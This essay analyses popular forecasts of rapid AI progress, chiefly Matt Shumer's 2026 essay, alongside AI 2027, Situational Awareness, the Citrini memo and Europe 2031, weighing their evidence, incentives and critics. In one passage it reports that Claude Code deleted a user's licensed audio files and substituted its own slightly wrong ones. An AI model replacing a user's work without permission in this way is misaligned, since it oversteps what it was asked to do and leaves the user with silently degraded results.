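# Popular forecasts of rapid AI progress: their evidence, their analogies and their critics

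## The essays and what they predict

Popular forecasts of rapid AI progress are essays and stories, written since 2024 for readers outside the AI industry, whose authors expect artificial intelligence to change work, business and politics within a few years. Some argue from trend lines, while others narrate the future as if it had already happened, with invented companies and headlines. The best known is Matt Shumer's "Something Big Is Happening" of February 2026, which has reportedly had more than 80 million views, according to its Wikipedia article.

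Two terms come up in almost all of them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all of it. (Writers draw both lines in different places.) The six texts at issue, in order of appearance:

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, told readers outside San Francisco's AI circles that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that superintelligence would follow by the end of the decade. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, and by then ran an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).
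- April 2025: Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and overtakes people at every task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the forecasting nonprofit behind it, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style for a wide public.
- September 2025: Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic known for his work on DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaGo, wrote "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" against the view that AI progress had stalled. He drew on several sets of test results to claim that AI's abilities were still growing exponentially, as PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reported.
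- February 2026: Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, the shortened text that Fortune printed, told the people in his life who work outside the industry that what had happened to programmers was about to happen to them. He is co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant.
- February 2026: James Van Geelen, founder of an investment-analysis firm, and Alap Shah wrote for investors. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* takes the form of a memo from June 2028, by which time AI has worked so well that layoffs have pushed US unemployment to 10.2% and the stock market has lost 38% of its value.
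- June 2026: Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues (2026), in *Europe 2031*, a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, warned European politicians and officials that the continent will lose control of its own future unless it overhauls its AI policy now.

The six essays are not independent, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In Europe 2031's *About* (2026), Juijn and colleagues name *AI 2027* as a major inspiration, and the AI Futures Project's *About Us* thanks Daan Juijn, among others, for reviewing that earlier scenario before it came out. Schrittwieser, Shumer and the Europe 2031 group all draw the same comparison with the early days of Covid.

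Most of the writers also work in AI or invest in it. Shah is an AI entrepreneur and investor, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. The Europe 2031 group took no money from the AI industry, though one member is a partner in a venture capital fund and another works at Google DeepMind. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit whose chief operating officer also helps manage an AI venture fund. These ties have no bearing on whether a given prediction is true, but they mean that readers cannot treat the writers' sincerity as a substitute for evidence, even though there is no particular reason to doubt it.

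### Four kinds of claim

Shumer moves between four kinds of claim, sometimes within a paragraph, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the next.

Shumer begins with what AI can do now: "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job." This is a claim about capability, meaning what an AI system can do when tested, and anyone can check it today by giving the same model the same work. Researchers usually test capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems. Shumer instead draws on his own work, which is real evidence but comes from one user in one line of work. He describes asking for an app, leaving the computer for four hours, and returning to tens of thousands of lines of code that the model had written and then tested by clicking through the finished app.

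He then predicts that "the capability for massive disruption could be here by the end of this year". The date is useful, but he doesn't say how to measure "massive disruption", and no outcome would disprove a claim that it "could" be here. Aschenbrenner's "strikingly plausible" has the same problem, since one reader will take it to mean 20% and another 70%.

Shumer also makes a sweeping claim about jobs and society, that "nothing that can be done on a computer is safe in the medium ...". Whether this proves true depends on both AI capability and diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by people, firms and institutions. Diffusion depends on prices, law, liability and habit. A model that drafts a good contract does not by itself put a lawyer out of work, because somebody has to buy it, trust it and answer for its mistakes. Shumer acknowledges that the effects will take time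 to spread through the economy, and he expects change to come later in licensed professions and heavily regulated industries.

The advice to "spend one hour a day experimenting with AI" comes last, and it is less closely tied to the rest than it seems. An hour a day with a $20 subscription might help an accountant even if no accountant ever loses a job to AI. Someone who fully believed the forecast could also doubt that an hour a day would protect anybody from the upheaval it predicts. A reader who tries the advice and finds it useful has therefore learned something about the tools but little about whether the forecast is right.

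These claims are mixed together most in Shumer's statement that people in the industry are "not making predictions", only describing what has already occurred in their own jobs, "and warning you that you're next". That warning is a large prediction. It follows from what has happened in their jobs only if programming is typical of office work in the ways that matter, and programmers' experience cannot show whether it is.

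The other texts give different weight to capability, consequences and advice. Schrittwieser writes mostly about what AI can do and how that is changing. Van Geelen and Shah assume the capability and devote their memo to its consequences: firms lay off office workers, the workers spend less, and the firms that sell to them protect their margins by buying more AI and laying off more people. Rapid progress in AI would not show that they were right, because the doubtful steps in their story are economic. Kokotajlo and colleagues decline to give advice and describe their goal as "predictive accuracy". The Europe 2031 group, by contrast, wants to "shake the continent into action". Its summary ends with five recommendations, the first being a peacetime investment programme in computing power, chips and energy on a scale Europe has never attempted.

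### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about the future with a date and, ideally, a probability. "There is a 30% chance that US unemployment will be above 8% in December 2027" is a forecast. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, not necessarily the one its authors think most likely. *AI 2027*, the Citrini memo and *Europe 2031* are scenarios. The other three are essays that contain forecasts, most of which lack probabilities.

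Detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Eli Lifland, the second-listed author of *AI 2027*, acknowledged this trade-off in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when a particular one is improbable.

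The year in the title of *AI 2027* has caused a good deal of confusion, but an example with invented numbers clears up most of it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year, the mode, is 2027. The median, the year in which the running total passes 50%, is 2030. This forecaster could honestly put "2027" on the cover while thinking there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of that year.

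In *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion (AI research speeding up sharply because AI does the research) had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in which things move faster than in roughly four out of five futures. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it was the future that seemed most likely to the team, though the real one would probably differ in many ways. These descriptions seem to conflict, but they are largely compatible if the single most likely year comes before the median. The scenario's website did not carry a prominent note about this until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, by which time many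 readers had presumably taken the title as a predicted date.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that events become much less predictable from 2027 onwards, when AI speeds up AI research in their story. They built the entries for 2025 and 2026 largely by extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. A critic can fairly judge the entries up to the end of 2026 as forecasts, but should judge the later ones more leniently.

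The other two scenarios carry firmer disclaimers. Van Geelen and Shah call their memo "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface and say it is meant to prepare readers for "left tail risks", an investors' term for unlikely and very bad outcomes. Juijn and colleagues write that their storyline is not a prediction either and that the exact dates are beside the point. But they also make forecasts outside the story, which that disclaimer does not cover. In the summary, they state without qualification that AI's impact will match or exceed that of the Industrial Revolution and will arrive "in years rather than decades".

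Disclaimers also tend to get lost when other people repeat a forecast. Lichtenberg (2026) summarised the Citrini memo for Fortune in *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*. He called the memo a hypothetical scenario, but also wrote that Citrini "forecasts" mass layoffs and had "predicted" the end of travel booking platforms. Pearl (2026), in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*, thinks this is unavoidable. Pearl once published a book of hypothetical disasters and told readers not to base decisions on it, but they asked him for advice anyway.

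Pearl also complains that writers of such stories pick an apocalyptic ending and work backwards to it. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they did the reverse, writing one period after another until they reached an ending, then discarding the draft and starting again. Their account is at least specific, and they later added a second, more hopeful ending branching from roughly the same premises. Working forwards guards against a rigged conclusion but doesn't solve the multiplication problem, which affects any long chain of events, whichever end the writer starts from.

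### Two more terms, and where AI stands

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *AI 2027* and *Europe 2031* are plainly about change on that scale. Shumer compares AI to Covid and expects something "much, much bigger", which could mean almost anything. Van Geelen and Shah describe office work collapsing, but the main figures in their memo are those of a severe recession. A person could accept one of these pictures and reject the others, so it isn't useful to treat "AI will change everything" as a position that all six share.

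A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases. The usual objection to predictions of mass unemployment is a base-rate argument: earlier technologies destroyed jobs and then created more of them. In the Citrini Research memo, Van Geelen and Shah concede that this argument had been right for two centuries. They cite cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. But they answer that each of those new jobs still needed a human, whereas AI is improving at the very tasks displaced workers would turn to. Much of the dispute over these essays is, like this one, about whether the past cases belong in the same set as the new one.

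The essays are best judged against AI as it is in December 2026, because a picture even a year old is badly out of date. The strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They work as agents, carrying out long tasks alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, as Europe 2031 had already observed in June, when it added that AI was beginning to run its own research. By then Anthropic had also built Claude Mythos, which it withheld from public release and which Europe 2031 judged capable enough to reshape cybersecurity. Adoption has been less even. According to the summary of Europe 2031, data-protection rules kept most European civil servants from using the leading systems at all in the period up to June 2026.

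## The case for alarm

Fortune's shortened text of Shumer's essay lacks two passages that matter a great deal to the argument: one on how fast AI's abilities are growing, and one on AI models that help to build their successors. Shumer never sets out his case in steps, but with those passages restored it runs roughly like this:

1. AI already does the technical part of Shumer's own job, and does it better than he would.
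2. Programming went first because the AI companies chose to start there. AI that writes good code speeds up the making of the next AI, so other kinds of work will follow, and soon.
3. AI is a substitute for thinking work in general, so people who lose one office job to it cannot escape by retraining for another.
4. People in the industry see this before the public does, because most of the public have tried only free or outdated versions.
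5. So anyone who works at a screen should start preparing now.

### From programming to everything else

Shumer is not alone in reporting that AI has changed programming. Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) reports that by February 2026 many engineers had stopped writing code altogether and were telling AI what to write. Shumer describes a sudden shift, but developers told Fortune that the change had come slowly over the previous year. They were also still building software, by directing the AI systems that wrote the code. Their experience is good evidence that AI has taken over the writing of code, but weaker evidence that it has taken over the job, because somebody still has to decide what is worth building and whether the result is any good.

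Shumer thought the newest models were starting to do that too. He wrote in the full essay that GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model OpenAI released on 5 February, "had something that felt, for the first time, like judgment. Like taste." The blog post *AI and taste* (2026) agreed with him about the model but found parts of the essay "framed a little too dramatically". If they are right, programmers are losing the part of the job they had most expected to keep. But this is a report of how a model felt to use, and nobody can check it the way they can check that a program runs.

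The most important question in the argument is why AI changed programming first, because the answer determines whether accountants and lawyers should expect the same. Shumer says the AI companies chose programming because a model that writes code well can help build a better model. Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding* gives the same motive, a fast track to AGI, as well as revenue from business customers. Shumer also cites OpenAI's own documentation, which describes GPT-5.3 Codex as the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation on its own.

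A hypothetical example shows why this loop alarms people. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each generation helps enough that the next takes only 80% as long. The next three generations would take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, and even an endless series would fit into five years. No real process continues like that forever, but a handful of steps would be enough to cause alarm. If instead each generation is harder to build than the last, and AI's help doesn't fully make up for the added difficulty, each takes longer and there is no explosion.

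Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, gives a reason to expect the waits to shrink. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he estimates that fewer than a hundred top human researchers may be driving the biggest innovations. A company with an AI as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies. But the help OpenAI described in February was much more modest. Debugging a training run saves engineers' time but falls short of designing a successor.

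A less alarming explanation for why programming went first is that code is easy to check. A computer can run a program and test it in seconds, so a model in training can get clear feedback on each of many thousands of attempts. No such test exists for whether legal advice is sound. Fortune noted that features like these made software easier to automate fully, and that other office work might be harder. Other fields will follow once the companies turn to them if programming went first simply because the companies chose it, but programmers are a poor guide to other workers if it went first because machines can check code. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the argument includes no estimate of how much each contributes.

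Shumer told Intelligencer, New York magazine's news site, that what engineers see is about a year ahead of what everyone else has. The interview appears in part in QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026). He said a model might be at "level 50" in code and level 20 in law, and its successor at 100 in code and 50 in law. The levels are made up, but on these numbers law trails code by one generation of models. If that lag is about a year, lawyers in early 2027 should be about where programmers were in early 2026.

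### Nowhere to retrain

Shumer's third step is to answer the base-rate argument about jobs, much as Van Geelen and Shah do. He argues that factory workers could become office workers, and shop staff could move into logistics, because each earlier technology took over only one kind of work, whereas AI "gets better at everything simultaneously".

This is a serious point because it explains why the old pattern held and why it might stop. But AI can improve at everything at once without improving at the same speed everywhere, and by Shumer's own figures its progress is uneven. Accountancy would be no refuge for a programmer if it lagged programming by one year, but a fifteen-year lag would make the move an ordinary career change. Shumer also lists some refuges, including work that depends on long-standing trust or physical presence, and says they will "buy time", but somebody choosing a degree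 needs to know how much.

Shumer's full essay lists milestones as evidence of AI's breadth. In 2022 AI could not do basic arithmetic reliably and might say that 7 × 8 = 54. In 2023 it could pass the bar exam, in 2024 it could write working software and explain graduate-level science, and by late 2025 some of the world's best engineers had handed over most of their coding. These are very different tasks with no common scale, so they show that AI's abilities have spread but not how fast they are growing.

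Shumer relies on METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, for his evidence on the speed of progress. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. Shumer cites a time horizon that doubles roughly every seven months, perhaps falling to every four.

### Why the public might not have noticed

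Shumer says outsiders don't see this progress because most people use free versions of AI, which he put at more than a year behind the paid ones. He compares this to judging smartphones by a flip phone. A lawyer friend of his keeps finding reasons why AI won't work at his firm, while the managing partner of another firm uses it for hours a day. The partner says it is like having a team of associates, and he expects it to do most of his own work before long if it keeps improving.

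This works well as a reply to one common objection. Someone who caught ChatGPT inventing facts in 2023 and then stopped following AI knows very little about it in 2026. But Shumer overreaches when he says that anyone who still doubts the progress either hasn't used current models, has an incentive to play them down, or is relying on experience from 2024. He leaves out people who use the best models every day and disagree with him about what they will lead to.

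Heavy users are not a neutral sample either, since people who find a tool useless stop paying for it. Shumer also cites Amodei's prediction that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and adds that many in the industry think it too cautious. Industry insiders are well placed to judge what next year's model will be able to do, but much less so to judge how quickly insurance firms will change their hiring.

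### What the conclusion needs

Shumer's advice to prepare now depends on fewer premises than he gives. There must be a fair chance that AI will disrupt the reader's own work within a few years, and starting to prepare today must be worth more than starting later.

Shumer's argument depends on the step from programming to other work. If programming turns out to be a special case, his warning applies only to programmers. The argument doesn't need his account of his own job, because other engineers' experience would serve as well. It also doesn't need the idea that AI speeds up its own development. Without that, change would come more slowly, but steady improvement could still reach most office work within a career. Nor does it need the point about free versions of AI tools, which explains why doubters' impressions may be out of date but doesn't make the forecast more likely.

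The claim that there is nowhere to retrain makes the outlook worse, but it also makes it more doubtful that an hour a day with AI would protect anybody. Shumer answers that people can gain by being early, but he concedes that "once everyone figures it out, the advantage disappears". He undercuts his own advice by giving it to tens of millions of people and asking them to pass it on. His advice to build up savings and be careful with new debt is much sounder, because it helps a household through almost any kind of trouble and would remain reasonable if the forecast were mostly wrong.

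### Waiting for proof and following trends

Schrittwieser's case for alarm does not depend on anyone's personal experience. In his September 2025 essay, he argues that commentators see AI make mistakes at a task and conclude that it will never do the task properly, even though a few years earlier the idea of AI attempting it at all would have been science fiction.

People can easily mistake AI's current failures for a lasting limit. Suppose a worker's typical task takes eight hours, while AI can manage one-hour tasks and that length doubles every six months. AI will need three doublings, or a year and a half, to reach eight hours. For most of that time, the worker can try every new model and correctly conclude that it can't do the job, but would be wrong to assume from this that the next one will fail too. A limit could still exist, though, so Schrittwieser's argument depends on the trend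 continuing.

*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), by Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, names two habits of mind. Empiricists wait for proof that something is happening, while extrapolators project trends forward. Hammond compares the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 to the moment before a tsunami when the sea draws back and most people on the beach carry on as before. By February 2026, he writes, most of them had left the beach, but many still ignored the official forecasts and expected to ride out the wave in a high-rise. The comparison illustrates the best argument for extrapolating, which is more about timing than about who has the better evidence, because people who wait for proof of a tsunami get it when the water arrives and it is too late to escape.

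Hammond's example of what he calls "exponential blindness" is a preprint from the same month as Shumer's essay, in which University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that the growth in METR's time horizons followed an S-curve and was about to level off. On the day it came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated time horizons of 14.5 hours for Opus and 6.5 hours for Codex, which the weekly roundup *AI #157* reported with a warning that both results were very noisy. (Codex, the model that shook Shumer most, may have scored lower because METR's test set-up did not suit it.) Hammond thinks the preprint was debunked immediately. The results do count against a plateau in early 2026, but growth may still level off later.

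His labels are a little unkind to the people who wait. Extrapolators also rely on evidence, the trend so far, and empiricists who ask how many lawyers have lost their jobs are asking about something task lengths don't measure. The tsunami analogy also makes extrapolation look safer than it is, because geologists know why the sea draws back and what comes next, whereas nobody has a comparably good theory of why AI's time horizon keeps doubling.

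### Shumer's defence

Within two days of posting the essay on X, Shumer was giving interviews about it. He told Intelligencer that he wrote it for his parents, whom he was visiting for the Super Bowl, because the good writing on the subject was "written for nerds by nerds". According to the interview's headline, he wasn't trying to scare anyone, and in the essay he says he is not writing to make readers feel helpless. But he also says that "most people won't hear it until it's too late", so readers who found the essay frightening had hardly misread it.

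He was more careful in interviews. On the technology talk show TBPN, he did not claim that AI would transform every field overnight, according to TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026). Shumer, whose father is a lawyer, thought AI could draft and review documents like a junior associate but would not argue cases in court for years. He thought partners might benefit greatly, while people starting out in law faced disruption. According to Wikipedia, he told CNBC that his "core message" was that working people should start to use AI and experiment with it. Few people would object to that advice, which is much weaker than the claim that no work done on a computer is safe.

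Some readers dismissed the essay because AI had helped to write it. Shumer agreed that it had, but told Intelligencer that if an essay written with AI's help got millions of views, the help was "clearly good enough". He had given Anthropic's Claude a stack of articles he admired, told it where he agreed and disagreed, and had it interview him with dozens of questions. The first round alone took over an hour. He then wrote a draft himself and went back to Claude for criticism and wording.

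The number of views shows that the essay was readable, but not whether it was true. Shumer describes the code he wants and leaves for four hours, but he spent hours working on this essay of about 5,000 words, supplying the opinions and writing the first draft. That difference fits his view that other work lags behind programming, and it suggests that the lag was still considerable in February 2026.

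Shumer gave his most interesting defence in a Business Insider interview that same week, excerpted in Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*. "Even if there is a 20% chance of this happening, people deserve to know", he said, and to have time to prepare. He was granting a low figure for the sake of argument, not giving his own estimate. It is also unclear what "this" covers, which matters because someone might sensibly give a 40% chance to heavy losses of entry-level jobs and 2% to an upheaval larger than Covid.

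The remark is hard to reconcile with the essay, in which Shumer writes that he *knows* the next two to five years will be disorienting. A reader told "I know" may reasonably act differently from one told "one chance in five". The 20% version is the better argument, though, because it requires only a real possibility that programming is typical of office work. The remaining dispute is over how much harm a false alarm would do. For some people, even a good probability estimate is of little use without a date. Shumer's father is a few years from retirement and hopes to reach it before the change comes, but he can't tell from a range of one to five years whether he will.

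### People who changed their minds in 2026

Several well-known observers of AI moved towards the alarmed view during 2026. A change in someone's published opinion is usually better evidence than a repetition of it, because admitting a mistake is hard. But these are only a few people, and we can't tell from them how many others moved away from the alarmed view.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has forecast AI progress for years, had the clearest reason to expect it to speed up. She had predicted that time horizons would reach 24 hours only at the end of 2026, but in February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at 14.5 hours. For her prediction to hold, the horizon would have had to grow by only about two thirds in ten months, when it had lately been doubling every three or four. In March she revised her forecast to expect faster progress. Because she had given a number and a date, she and everyone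 else could see the original forecast failing. That forecast was about capability, however, and its failure barely affects the argument about jobs.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson moved the same way in September, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a widely followed podcast on AI, did so in November. Around the start of 2025, Patel had written that AI was where Covid had been in late February 2020. The screenwriter August (2025) quoted that line with a sense of recognition in *Something's Coming*. Yet in early 2026 Patel would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

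A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That is impressive evidence, but mathematics is like programming in the way that matters most here, because a computer can check a formal proof just as it can test a program. AI research can partly be checked this way too, since a training run ends in a score. But choosing which of a hundred possible runs is worth the money is closer to what Shumer called taste, and Patel's shorter timeline depends on AI getting good at that as well.

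## The case that the essays are hype

Within two days of Shumer's post, critics were calling it hype, but they meant different things. Some thought he was wrong about the tools, others thought he was selling something, and a few accepted much of what he said but wished he had said it less frighteningly. A forecast can be right even if its author is greedy and its style sensational, but it is much less likely to be right if the tools don't work.

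### What Shumer left out

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has criticised large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) for years. His response, *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype", and his main complaint was about AI's errors. Shumer writes that when he tests an app the AI has built, "it's usually perfect", but he doesn't say how often or how it fails. He also doesn't mention that METR's best-known time horizons require only a 50% success rate, or that another METR study found experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. He ignores a review by Caltech and Stanford researchers of the reasoning errors that advanced models make.

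Marcus disputes "usually perfect" by citing the experience of Kelsey Piper, a writer who is often optimistic about AI. She found Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, perfect at some times and maddening at others. Her app used correctly pronounced English sounds, which a teacher had given her permission to use. Claude Code once deleted them and substituted AI-generated ones that were all slightly wrong. Like Shumer's account, this is an anecdote, so it does not show how common such failures are. But somebody clicking through a finished app could easily miss this sort of error, because every button would still work.

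How much errors matter depends on how long they take to find. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours, and AI gets it right three times in four. If checking the result takes one hour, and the person redoes the failures from scratch, the job takes three hours on average, which saves five. If checking takes seven hours, because the only way to know that a contract is sound is to work through it clause by clause, the average is nine hours, one more than without AI. Shumer's apps are probably fairly quick to check. The objection therefore has more force against his prediction about lawyers than against his account of his own job.

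Rarer errors can also be harder to catch. Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*, argues that reviewers become complacent as the AI they are checking improves. A programmer friend of Marcus's made much the same point about the newest coding tools, which he found more dangerous because they were so nearly right. Kahn, who is Fortune's AI editor, has himself written a book predicting that AI would transform office work by 2029, and he thinks Shumer may be "directionally right" but too early.

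Marcus did agree with Shumer that "something has changed recently" and that users could leave the latest systems to do more on their own. They disagree mainly about how often the results are right and whether the code is secure. Marcus sometimes sets the bar too high. He told Kahn that no AI could reliably do every five-hour task people can do without error, but no person could do that either. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip notes that time horizons also grow exponentially at 80% reliability, though the tasks are shorter, which partly answers Marcus's complaint about the 50% threshold.

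Shumer also left out evidence that would have helped him. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares AI's work with that of human experts on professional tasks, including legal and medical ones. Kahn reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which came out before the models that so impressed Shumer, matched the experts across a wide range of these tasks. He then discounts this result because the human experts agreed with one another's assessments only about 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them only 66% of the time. He infers that an automated check of professional work might be wrong in a third of cases. That seems too harsh, because the grader agreed with the experts almost as often as they agreed with one another. Much professional work has no agreed right answer, which makes it hard to certify whether it comes from an AI or a person.

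Techdirt's *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* recommends the essay but complains that Shumer never seriously discusses AI's harms, such as pollution from data centres and the use of AI to weaken unions. Most of this criticism concerns whether AI is good for people, not how fast it will advance. The two questions are connected, however, because local opposition can stop data centres. In the first quarter of 2026 it blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

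### What Shumer had to gain

Tim Rice of the Daily Wire wrote, "Guy who sells AI tools warns us AI is coming for every job", in one of many reactions collected in Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning*. Shumer discloses near the start of the essay that he has spent six years building an AI startup and investing in the field. The $20 subscriptions he recommends are to Claude and ChatGPT, neither of which is his. He also suggests that readers follow him on X to find out which model is best, so the most direct benefit to him was attention. He could also benefit from a general rise in demand for AI.

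Critics also had a specific reason to distrust him. On 5 September 2024 Shumer released a language model called Reflection 70B, a retrained version of Meta's freely available Llama 3.1, and called it "the world's top open-source model". He posted a chart of benchmark scores as evidence and credited the results to a technique that let the model check its answers before giving them. The technology news site VentureBeat printed the scores as he gave them, and acknowledged this five days later in *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations* (2024).

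The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Reflection did worse than the Llama model it was supposedly built on, according to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024). Shumer blamed a fault in uploading the model's files. VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024) reported that Artificial Analysis also tested a private version, which did impressively but fell short of the original claims. Some users found signs that the model was really Anthropic's Claude under another name. Shumer had also invested in Glaive, the startup that supplied the training data. He said he had disclosed this before, though not when he released the model.

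One X user accused Shumer of fraud. On 10 September Shumer apologised, saying "I got ahead of myself when I announced this project" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI*, 2024). He said he had acted on the information he had at the time, but did not explain the gap in the scores.

VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) describes the explanation that Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, offered about a month later. A bug in the scoring code had inflated some results. Correcting it lowered the score on the mathematics benchmark MATH from 79.7% to 70.8%. Of the other five scores, three also fell and two rose slightly. Chaudhary denied that the model had relayed Claude's answers, said that Shumer had no access to the servers, and admitted that they should not have launched without testing.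 Several critics remained unconvinced, and one pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that fitted the explanation. Shumer later repeated the training himself and published his own account, *Final Reflection 70B Update*.

The reports from 2024 show that Shumer announced results other people couldn't reproduce, and that he failed to mention a relevant investment when he did so. They don't establish whether anyone meant to deceive. Because Shumer published scores and released the model, strangers could show within days that something was wrong. Nobody can run the same kind of check on the description of his Monday that he published in 2026.

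Olson (2026), a Bloomberg columnist, calls Shumer's past exaggerations "beside the point" in *The AI panic ignores something important*. But Olson also describes the essay as "more testimony than evidence", which makes Shumer's record very relevant to whether readers should believe it.

When people profit from a claim, their word is much weaker evidence for it, but that doesn't make it evidence against it. In an invented example, a programmer with nothing to sell would say "AI now does my technical work" in 90% of the cases where it is true and 10% of the cases where it isn't. A reader who thought the claim 50% likely should then move to 90%. If someone who sells AI would say it in 95% of the cases where it is true and 60% of the cases where it isn't, the same reader should move only to about 61%.

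This discount applies only to claims that readers must take on Shumer's word, such as the four hours away from the computer, the nearly perfect apps and the unnamed managing partner. Readers can check other premises for themselves. The reliability of METR's measurements, for example, doesn't depend on who cites them. An author with something to sell may cite only the convenient ones, so a wary reader should look for the rest.

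People with money in AI do not always raise alarm about it. In May 2026, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, dismissed the forecasts of mass job losses, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'*. Anyone who ignores Shumer because he has money in AI should ignore the firm's reassurance for the same reason.

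A warning about AI can still be called hype after its author gives up a financial stake. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and gave up his Anthropic shares. He warned that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He was warning of human extinction, a much larger claim than Shumer's about jobs. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thinks giving up the shares protected Coxon from the charge of profiting. Forlini still found his post vague, "with no proof", and wanted emails, screenshots or examples of warnings that managers had ignored.

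Lichtenberg reports that three Anthropic safety researchers publicly backed Coxon, one of them calling his account "broadly accurate". They were criticising their own employer, which makes them more believable about how the company works and what its staff fear. Their support is much weaker evidence that the fears are justified, because colleagues tend to share assumptions.

### Fear

Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who both work on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, are enthusiastic about AI. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing* (2026), they agree that AI can do complex tasks at record speed and that people should adapt, but they object to how Shumer presents this. They argue that anyone who opens with a pandemic that killed millions must expect to frighten people, and that frightened people miss opportunities and press legislators to restrict AI. They would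 rather he had promoted laws like Montana's, which limits government interference with people's use of computing, or a tax credit for training workers in AI.

The critics are right that Shumer's essay frightened people. Nahman, in *The "world" according to AI pushers*, describes reading it in bed with a tightening chest. Shumer told Intelligencer that he would rather people knew and could prepare than be "blindsided". Whether the essay was too frightening depends on how likely the danger is, since a warning that is excessive for a 2% risk may be about right for a 40% one.

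The complaint about bad policy also depends on which policies one favors. Marcus dislikes the essay at least as much as Chilson and Frazier do, but he wants a dedicated AI regulator and a global treaty, so he might welcome some of the pressure on legislators that worries them.

Chilson and Frazier also make the essay sound wilder than it is. They accuse Shumer of encouraging pandemic-style panic, when his advice is to buy a subscription, practise daily and save some money. They also think he contradicts himself by saying that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future and that anybody can now build an app. Both can be true, because millions of people can drive a car without having any say in how it was designed.

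### Fiction taken as prediction

*Europe 2031* opens with a woman called Caroline splashing cold water on her face in a Washington bathroom, her hands shaking. By the end she has failed to get Europe to act, quit her job and come to depend on a billionaire friend, and her mother has died. Pearl makes fun of this, but his worry that readers take fiction for prediction despite disclaimers is serious. He finds it frightening that members of the European Parliament have read *Europe 2031*.

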